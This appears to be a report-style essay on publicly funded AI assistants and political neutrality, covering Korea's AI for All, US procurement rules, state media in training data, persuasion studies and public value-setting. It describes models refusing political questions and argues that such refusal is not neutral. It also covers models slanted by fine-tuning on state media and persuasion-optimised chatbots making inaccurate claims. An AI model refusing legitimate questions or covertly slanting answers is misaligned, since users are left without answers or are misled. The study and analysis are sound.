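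The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to criticise the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned with stopping people from gathering than with stopping complaints. The models could usually distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised that 95 per cent of the purely critical requests did not involve organising people.

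American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 per cent of the requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. Caution about China is therefore not unique to Chinese companies, and the study can't show how much of the difference comes from law.

The results of checking a public assistant also depend on the language of the test. The Chinese models dodged 2 per cent of political requests in English without openly refusing, and 23 per cent in Chinese, for example by giving heavily qualified advice. An inspector who counted only refusals, or tested only in English, would have missed much of the control over what the models said.

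A company's filter affects only that company's service, but restrictions trained into a model are copied along with it. A government could build a public assistant on a free Chinese model, remove the filter and still get refusals that come from the model's training. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the filter from those of the model, so a government would have to test the exact version it planned to use itself.

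### The American purchasing order

The US government has mainly used its power as a customer. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only what agencies buy because, it says, government should be hesitant to regulate how private models work (Federal Register, 2025).

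The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break them. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy and documents that summarise a model's training, risks and test results, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

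The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, argued that the order would promote censorship because agencies would withhold contracts from companies that did not accept the government's definition of neutrality. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argued that the guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. Both criticisms can be right, because a vague rule with little independent testing lets officials punish a company whose answers they dislike and overlook the same fault in another.

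The disclosure requirements are more useful, because any government that buys an assistant for the public could ask for the same documents and reporting channel without defining a forbidden ideology. The American rules concern tools for federal staff and do not give ordinary residents an assistant or a right to complain about one.

In a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance took the argument beyond purchasing. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, were extremely secular and extremely progressive, and would build their worldview into every answer. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes his example, a claim that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so it could not report an intruder's race or gender. He gave no details that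 would let anyone check the claim.

Vance was talking about private companies, and he promised to protect free speech but did not propose a rule. The exception he made for Musk is hard to defend after the Grok incidents. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, pointed out that Musk is the one who has been caught doing what Vance described. But Vance's broader question about AI, "who do they answer to?", is fair whichever way a chatbot's answers lean, because voters cannot remove the people who decide how ChatGPT or Grok discusses abortion.

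### ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates

A company can also adapt its assistant to suit a government. In February 2026 Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that OpenAI was developing a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI group whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. This version would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

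That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. The details were still under discussion. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's own use, according to the story's opening as quoted in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Amrani, 2026). Residents would keep the global version, adapted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

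Some news outlets had earlier reported that every UAE resident would get ChatGPT Plus free. They were interpreting OpenAI's 2025 announcement *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which said the country would be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The announcement described this as giving people access to OpenAI's technology, which is not a promise to give everyone a paid subscription.

In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec stated that localisation should not override the document's main principles except to comply with the law. OpenAI also promised in it to be open about significant changes that local law requires. In the UAE, the company plans to notify users when content breaks local rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

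The legal exception is large in a country that makes it a crime to mock the state or its leaders online. A notice would still help, because users who know that something is missing can look elsewhere. A notice works less well for a political line, because fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can make every answer slightly more favourable to a government without removing anything a notice could flag. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is fine-tuning an existing model because that costs less than retraining one.

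For a democracy, the UAE project mainly shows that a government customer can ask for changes to what the assistant says. Malta's government could request better Maltese and correct information about local benefits, which residents would welcome. It could also ask, in the same negotiations, for gentler answers about a minister, and with a secret contract residents could not know whether it had.

### State media in training data and search results

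Governments can influence a model without dealing with its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in an open training dataset for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent.

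Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would remove only a small part of the material.

Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Commercial models also showed signs of influence. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75 per cent of cases. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance.

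The study also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, including Malta. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state media to see what changes. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates. That shows the material is still in their training data, but not that it affects their answers as much as it did in older models.

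Small languages are the most exposed, because a few publishers can supply much of the text written in them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in a large web dataset and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. In English the share was below 1 per cent, but within that share, outlets under state control rose from 39 per cent of pages in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. A broadcaster that keeps its articles from AI companies can therefore increase the proportion of these pages that comes from state-controlled outlets.

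Li and colleagues also tested search by asking four models who owned disputed territories such as Crimea and giving them state media articles to consult. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Giving a model sources from all the claimants made its answers more consistent between languages, but those answers agreed less often with Wikipedia. The models were old and small by current standards, so newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

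An operator can sensibly make official websites the preferred source for questions about tax deadlines. If it does the same for questions about whether a tax reform worked, users will get the government's assessment of its own policy. The operator could choose preferred sources separately for each type of question and publish the lists.

### How much a chatbot can persuade

Control over an assistant's answers matters because those answers can influence people, as two large studies from December 2025 found. In one of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual added little persuasive power, but later training raised it by up to 51 per cent and a different prompt by up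 to 27 per cent.

Those are two of the points that developers and operators control, and the prompt takes almost no effort to change. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model set up for maximum persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and around 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate. A month after some of the ordinary conversations, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

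In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. Even the smaller American effect was larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

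These results overstate the effect a slanted public assistant would have in an ordinary week. The participants were paid to discuss politics for several minutes with a chatbot designed to change their minds, and they reported their opinions on a scale instead of casting a vote. Most people use an assistant for tasks like writing a letter or fixing a spreadsheet. They also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, which the experiments left out.

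*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) is a smaller experiment that came closer to testing hidden slant. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot to think through unfamiliar political topics and divide a city budget. Some of the chatbots had a liberal or conservative slant that the participants weren't told about. Participants' choices moved in the direction of the slant, even when it opposed their own party. The sample was small, and the topics were deliberately obscure, so the effect would probably be weaker on familiar ones such as abortion or immigration. But a public assistant will get many questions about unfamiliar matters, such as a local planning dispute or a little-known ballot measure, where users have the least to check an answer against.

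### Leaving the choice to a company

A government that buys a commercial assistant and leaves its values alone is still making a choice of values. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models describe political figures and finds that their evaluations vary with where the developer is based. A developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows. The next section examines how far such leanings can be measured and whether any assistant can avoid them.

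There are good reasons to prefer a company's defaults to a minister's. OpenAI sells to people of every party in many countries, so it has less to gain than a Maltese minister from slanting answers about Maltese politics. Its assistant also existed before the scheme, and people could easily spot a change made only for Malta by asking the same question from abroad. The company's defaults may well be safer for a small country with a weak tradition of independent media.

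OpenAI's owners and home government may also influence what ChatGPT says. A developer that changes its model to keep American federal contracts may sell the same model everywhere else, because maintaining two versions costs money. A purchasing rule in Washington could then change the answers that residents of Malta get. Malta could reduce that risk by requiring OpenAI to publish every government-requested change it makes to ChatGPT's political answers, including changes requested by Malta's own ministers.

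## Can an assistant for everyone be politically neutral?

On 1 December, two weeks before AI for All was due to open, the opposition lawmaker Lee Jun-seok, who had met all three groups operating it, asked them to restrict political and social questions as little as possible. He predicted that journalists and students would begin by asking the assistant to evaluate President Lee Jae-myung's economic policy, and that a reply of "I can't answer that" would decide what people thought of the whole project.

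The companies had told Lee Jun-seok they wanted "moderate" guardrails. He argued that a company that tries to define "moderate" has to make a political judgement it never wanted to make and ends up at the centre of the controversy. He had heard that the government had given the operators no guidelines, so he saw no reason for them to worry about its reaction. He added that China already has enough AI that stays silent on politics. *이준석 “정치서 입 닫는 AI, 중국으로 충분…눈치 볼 이유 없다”* (이, 2026) reports no reply to him from the ministry or the operators.

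His point about guidelines is the weakest. The ministry decides how much computing power each company receives, so an operator has a reason to be careful even without a written rule.

Caution is also reasonable, because many people will take an answer from AI for All as the state's own. In October, Kim Jang-gyeom, a conservative lawmaker, asked who would compensate a pensioner whom the assistant misled about the basic pension. He warned that the project's state-led name could make people expect the government to pay, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answered that each service has an operator behind it, and promised to clarify how the companies would share liability. If people expect the state to pay for a pension error, they may also assume that it endorses the assistant's verdict on the president.

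Chatbots also make many mistakes about politics. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52 per cent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). These errors are a good reason for a public assistant to check its answers and show sources, but a weaker reason for it to refuse political questions, because residents who get no answer can ask one of those four chatbots instead.

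### Is refusing neutral?

An operator that refuses every political question usually helps the government, even if it applies the rule equally to all parties. A voter who asks about the president's economic record and gets no answer keeps whatever impression they already had from the news and official announcements, and governments have more ways than their critics to publicise their record.

Refusals may also protect some leaders more than others. In July, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) described a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticise leaders who restrict speech.

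A duty to be balanced can discourage coverage of controversial issues. From 1949, the American Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover such issues and present contrasting views. According to the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid these issues altogether. An AI assistant's operator could do the same if it feared complaints about balance.

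Refusing also makes a model's leanings harder to find. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. A chatbot that refuses a quiz may still lean one way when someone asks about taxes.

An assistant can decline to tell residents whom to vote for and still explain what each candidate proposes, which is easier to defend than a broader refusal.

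### Four standards

Refusal is one possible standard of neutrality. Another is balance, where the assistant presents each side's main arguments with similar care. A third is accuracy alone, where it says what the evidence supports, whichever side that helps.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed a fourth, maximum equal approval. Under it, the assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks accuracy is not enough because an answer can deceive using only true facts. For example, an assessment of economic policy that mentioned only rising exports could be correct but misleading.

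Stray also argues that an assistant can change people's minds and still be neutral. To avoid ever doing so, it would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts, because those are what persuade people. So we can't tell whether a chatbot is biased just from a shift in its users' opinions.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define political neutrality formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Their definition first excludes any answer if another wins more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where any change that gains approval from one side loses approval from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of the answer. If small changes of wording shift approval only slightly, and some answers favour each side, the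 two sides approve equally at exactly one point on the frontier.

Suppose an assistant could give three answers to the same question, and the two sides have equal numbers of people.

| Answer | Side A approves | Side B approves | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |
| Shared | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% |
| Refusal | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |

The refusal standard favors the refusal. Maximum equal approval rules it out because both sides approve more of either other answer. It then favors the shared answer, which has the smaller gap in approval between the two sides.

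The other two standards apply to the text of an answer, so these percentages can't show which answer meets them. The shared answer probably meets the balance standard best, but only if it presents both cases properly. The one-sided answer meets the accuracy standard best if it is true and the shared one contains an error. If none of the three contains an error, all of them, including the refusal, are acceptable on accuracy alone.

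If answers were judged only by the gap, the refusal would score as well as the shared answer. The one-sided answer would tie with the shared one if only average approval counted. If side A made up 60 per cent of the population, the one-sided answer would win by 60 per cent to 55, and a government with majority support could defend a slanted assistant as the popular choice.

The smallest-gap rule can go wrong when testers have only a few answers to compare. If one answer gets 90 per cent approval from side A and 60 from side B, and another gets 55 and 61, the rule picks the second, even though side A's approval is 35 points lower and side B's is only one point higher. Stray and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. That rule would pick the first answer, because 60 is higher than 55. The two rules gave similar results in their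 data, but the highest-approval rule seems safer for a public service.

### Can opponents approve of the same answer?

Stray and colleagues tested whether shared answers exist for real disputes by asking 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which presented each side in a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. Participants did not know where an answer came from. The scores below are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent approved.

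| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer scored only 0.06 lower with each side than an answer written to please that side. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answer also had almost no gap in approval between the two sides, but on all but one issue, another answer scored higher with at least one side and no lower with the other.

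Balanced answers lost more approval on some subjects than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one written for their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

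These results are encouraging for a public assistant because they suggest that most people would accept an answer that also includes their opponents' case. But the participants were paid to rate single answers to other people's questions. People asking their own questions about subjects they care about may be less willing to accept such an answer, and even in this study approval was lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged.

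### A fact that one side rejects

If a resident asks whether human activity is warming the climate, an assistant that refuses to answer withholds well-established knowledge, and one that gives both sides equal weight makes denial look as well supported as the science. Due impartiality avoids the second mistake by letting broadcasters give more weight to better-supported claims.

Maximum equal approval can fail here too. Suppose a correct answer gets 90 per cent approval from one side and 35 per cent from the other, while a vague answer about an ongoing debate gets 50 per cent from both. Both versions of the rule would pick the vague answer. Stray and colleagues designed their standard for disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon. They expect it to favour accurate answers because people will object to misleading arguments, but they haven't tested this.

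For a question about a carbon tax, the assistant could state the science and then give the best arguments for and against the tax. Testers would compare approval only among answers that had passed a fact check. This puts accuracy first, a choice that governments don't always make clear. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* points out that the American purchasing order of 2025 calls for both neutrality and truth-seeking without specifying how to reconcile them when they conflict.

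### A minority with no party

Balance usually means balance between the main parties. If both oppose exempting conscientious objectors from military service, an answer that quotes both parties includes no one who supports the objectors. An accurate answer makes no false claims about the objectors, but it can still omit their reasons. Refusing to answer also hurts them more than it hurts the majority, whose views are easy to find elsewhere.

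Under maximum equal approval, a minority's approval counts as much as the majority's, but only if the minority is recognised as one of the sides. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying sides from surveys, with a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides an answer has room for. An answer with five sides would guarantee a place only to groups of 20 per cent or more. To guarantee a place to a group of 2 per cent, about a million people in South Korea, an answer would need 50 sides, which is too many for people to read.

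An operator could instead count the people a policy directly affects as a side, however few they are. Someone would still have to decide who is affected, but surveying conscientious objectors, for example, is a practical way to check whether an answer describes their reasons fairly.

Stray and colleagues also found that opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, had little to do with whether people were liberal or conservative overall. A test that sorts people by party would miss much of the disagreement on those issues.

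### When the government is a party

Lee Jun-seok expects people's first question to be about the government that funds the assistant. Refusing to answer protects the government. A balanced answer is better because it must include the opposition's criticism, although the government can fill its side with official figures that critics may struggle to check.

Officials who enforce an accuracy standard may use it to punish judgements they dislike. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. Such a ranking isn't a simple matter of fact, because it depends on how much weight each action deserves.

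For maximum equal approval, the natural sides are the president's supporters and opponents. Neither flattery nor an attack would win high approval from both. But loyal supporters might reject a true and damaging fact, so the fact check has to come first here as well, and the ministry should have no part in it.

Politicians may also quote the assistant when it agrees with them. In October, President Lee used a Gemini answer to rebut a claim that it was unconstitutional for the heads of two law enforcement agencies to attend cabinet meetings. Lee Jun-seok replied that if the president was going to govern by asking Gemini, the country might as well make Gemini president, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 이준석 “통치 근거로 제미나이 드는 대통령, 대통령을 제미나이로 바꿔라*. His objection would have been stronger if the president's own government had been paying for the assistant.

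### How testers measure political leaning

In Anthropic's method, testers give a model paired prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another model grades whether the two answers are equally good. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation also uses a model as the grader. It includes questions in neutral and loaded wording, and the grader checks the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions presented as the tested model's own.

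Stray and colleagues criticise such company tests for using opaque methods, focusing narrowly on American liberals and conservatives, and not using human raters. The criticism of opaque methods seems unfair to Anthropic, which released its method as open source. But the lack of human raters is a weakness, because the grading model may share the leanings of the models it grades.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked people whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans and also found a liberal slant. Their method can detect slant that users notice, but not omissions they are unaware of. A refusal could also score well by favouring neither party.

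The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results of a June 2026 Washington Post test, which counted how often models gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent.

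AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the Post's article, reports that the test limited each answer to 30 words. In that space, a model may give only the argument it rates strongest, though it would also give the other side in a normal conversation. The sample may also have been small. All the shares that The Decoder reports are consistent with 30 answers per model, in which case one answer would move a score by about three points.

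Counting answers that include both sides also rewards balance on questions that may not call for it. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy.

The next table compares four tests. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) is the source for Anthropic's scores.

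| Test | What it measured | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Even-handedness score | 89% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Stray and colleagues, May 2026 | Liberal minus conservative approval of default answers | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Direction of biased answers | Left | Left | Left | Mostly right |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |

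Grok therefore looks even-handed in two tests, right-leaning in one and left-leaning in another. The testers used different versions of Grok, whose instructions xAI has changed repeatedly, and the tests measure different things. A model can treat paired requests alike and still lean one way when the user doesn't ask for a particular side. GPT has the strongest left lean, or ties for it, in every row, so its lean is more credible than any single score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

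None of the four tests covered the Korean models in AI for All or focused on Korean politics. A tester in Seoul could start with paired prompts, asking each service to evaluate President Lee's economic policies in one and his predecessor's in the other, and then compare the detail, sources and number of refusals.

### Approximate neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality means, and because training data, algorithms and conversations with users all introduce bias. It also argues that neutrality is not always desirable. But developers can still get closer to it, the paper says, because neutrality comes in degrees, an idea it takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

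Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, grouped by whether they apply to single answers, to a whole AI system or to the range of systems available. Refusal is one way to approximate it in a single answer. Offering people several assistants with different leanings is one way to do so across the range of systems. South Korea's three services could provide some of that variety, though less than one might expect from three services, because they share several models.

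The argument that full neutrality is impossible is convincing, because even deciding which questions are controversial or which facts to mention first requires a political judgement. But some answers are less slanted than others. In the approval study, instructing a GPT model to present both sides cut the gap in approval between liberals and conservatives from 0.12 to 0.01.

That result also shows a gap in Lee Jun-seok's proposal. With the lightest possible guardrails, AI for All would refuse less, but its answers would follow whatever leanings the Korean models learned in training. The operators should keep refusals as rare as he wants, but also instruct the models on how to handle disputes. Asked to evaluate the president's economic policy, the assistant could give the main figures with their sources, then the strongest arguments from his supporters and his critics. It could say plainly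 when one side's claim is false and leave the overall verdict to the user.

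## How could the public choose the assistant's values?

Someone has to write and approve the instructions that tell an assistant, for example, to present both sides of a dispute. For most assistants, a company does this. A government that wanted the public to decide instead could pass a law, appoint an independent board, ask citizens to deliberate or vote, or let each user choose among several assistants or settings.

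| Procedure | What it can decide | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Outer limits, and who writes the detailed rules | Operators of the public assistant, or every developer in the country | Parliament amends the law |
| Independent board | Detailed rules and the default for disputed questions | Operators that take public money | The board votes again |
| Public deliberation or voting | General principles, or a choice between a few policies | Nobody, unless a law or contract says so | Organisers repeat the process |
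| Choice by each user | Tone, length, and whether the assistant gives a verdict | Only that user | The user changes a setting or switches service |

A law would have the clearest authority, but it is a poor way to set detailed rules because legislators can't foresee how people will phrase their questions. Legislators also have a conflict of interest, since many questions will be about them. A board could change a rule within weeks. The limits on politicians' seats that protect some broadcasters' boards would suit it too. But few residents would know who its members were or think of its rules as their own. Most experiments so far have tested whether public participation can solve this problem.

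### Rules written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, asked American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a pilot, but a universal scheme would have to include them.

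Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no rule could fulfil.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scored 0.475, while one with 86 per cent in both scored 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement that everyone in one group agreed with needed support from 72.3 per cent of the other. This protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but not a smaller one whose votes are counted within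 a larger group.

The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's list had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They reworded each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model first revises its own answers to fit a written set of principles and learns from the revisions. It then uses the principles to pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and further training rewards answers like the ones it picked. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

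The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models' political leanings did not measurably differ.

The public's model was more willing than the other model to answer controversial questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But on political survey questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible", but they hadn't voted on whether an assistant should refuse a political question or present both sides, so the training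 determined that.

Huang and colleagues added each principle independently, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them. They did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this had not yet been investigated for models trained this way.

The organisers kept the final decision. They moderated the statements and set the cut-off, and Anthropic didn't have to use the result in Claude. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles also govern the model for people who disagree with them. The scoring required far more than a bare majority, and a company's own rules also apply to people who disagree. But the objection is stronger for a public assistant, because those people would have to help pay for it.

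### What OpenAI accepted and rejected

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of judgement, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

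OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed with participants about half the time.

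OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes the changes that OpenAI adopted and rejected. One adopted change clarified an existing rule by stating that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change until it had done more work on safeguards.

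OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not treating the rankings as a vote. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider the effect of millions of people making the same request. In the British persuasion experiments, tailoring added little persuasive power, which weakens OpenAI's case on tailored content. However, a campaign could still use tailoring to promise different things to different voters.

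OpenAI's staff weighed these risks in internal reviews, and the company did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that the company, not the surveyed public, kept the authority to decide. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. That description is too generous, because the company can set the survey's results aside.

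### Switzerland's charter

Apertus came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research programme led by the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The launch of Alps, a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer with about 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, prompted the decision to build a model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

The developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide the model on controversial subjects. Its 11 articles fill a little over two pages and draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism, according to *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report. One article says that humans must keep control and that the assistant should not encourage unhealthy dependence.

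To test public agreement, the developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents and used the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. On average, 90.8 per cent agreed, or 97.3 per cent if neutral answers are excluded.

The survey is weak evidence that the charter reflects specifically Swiss values, because few people anywhere would oppose "clear, accurate, and useful responses". Respondents never had to choose between conflicting articles. When they ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first. They ranked collective decision-making, the article closest to Switzerland's political traditions, among the lowest. The article on resolving conflicts between values also ranked among the lowest, although it may matter most when a resident asks about a divisive referendum.

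During training, the developers used another model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge how well possible answers followed the charter. They gave it the charter's full text and had it score each answer from 1 to 9, then trained Apertus towards the answers with higher scores. Chinese models often avoid some political subjects, so a public project should check whether its judge marks down good answers on those subjects. A judge from another country could have different blind spots, so using several would be safer.

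The researchers kept the final decision on the charter. They planned to invite wider public participation, which would test agreement better if people could propose changes and vote on alternatives.

### Proposals from 2026

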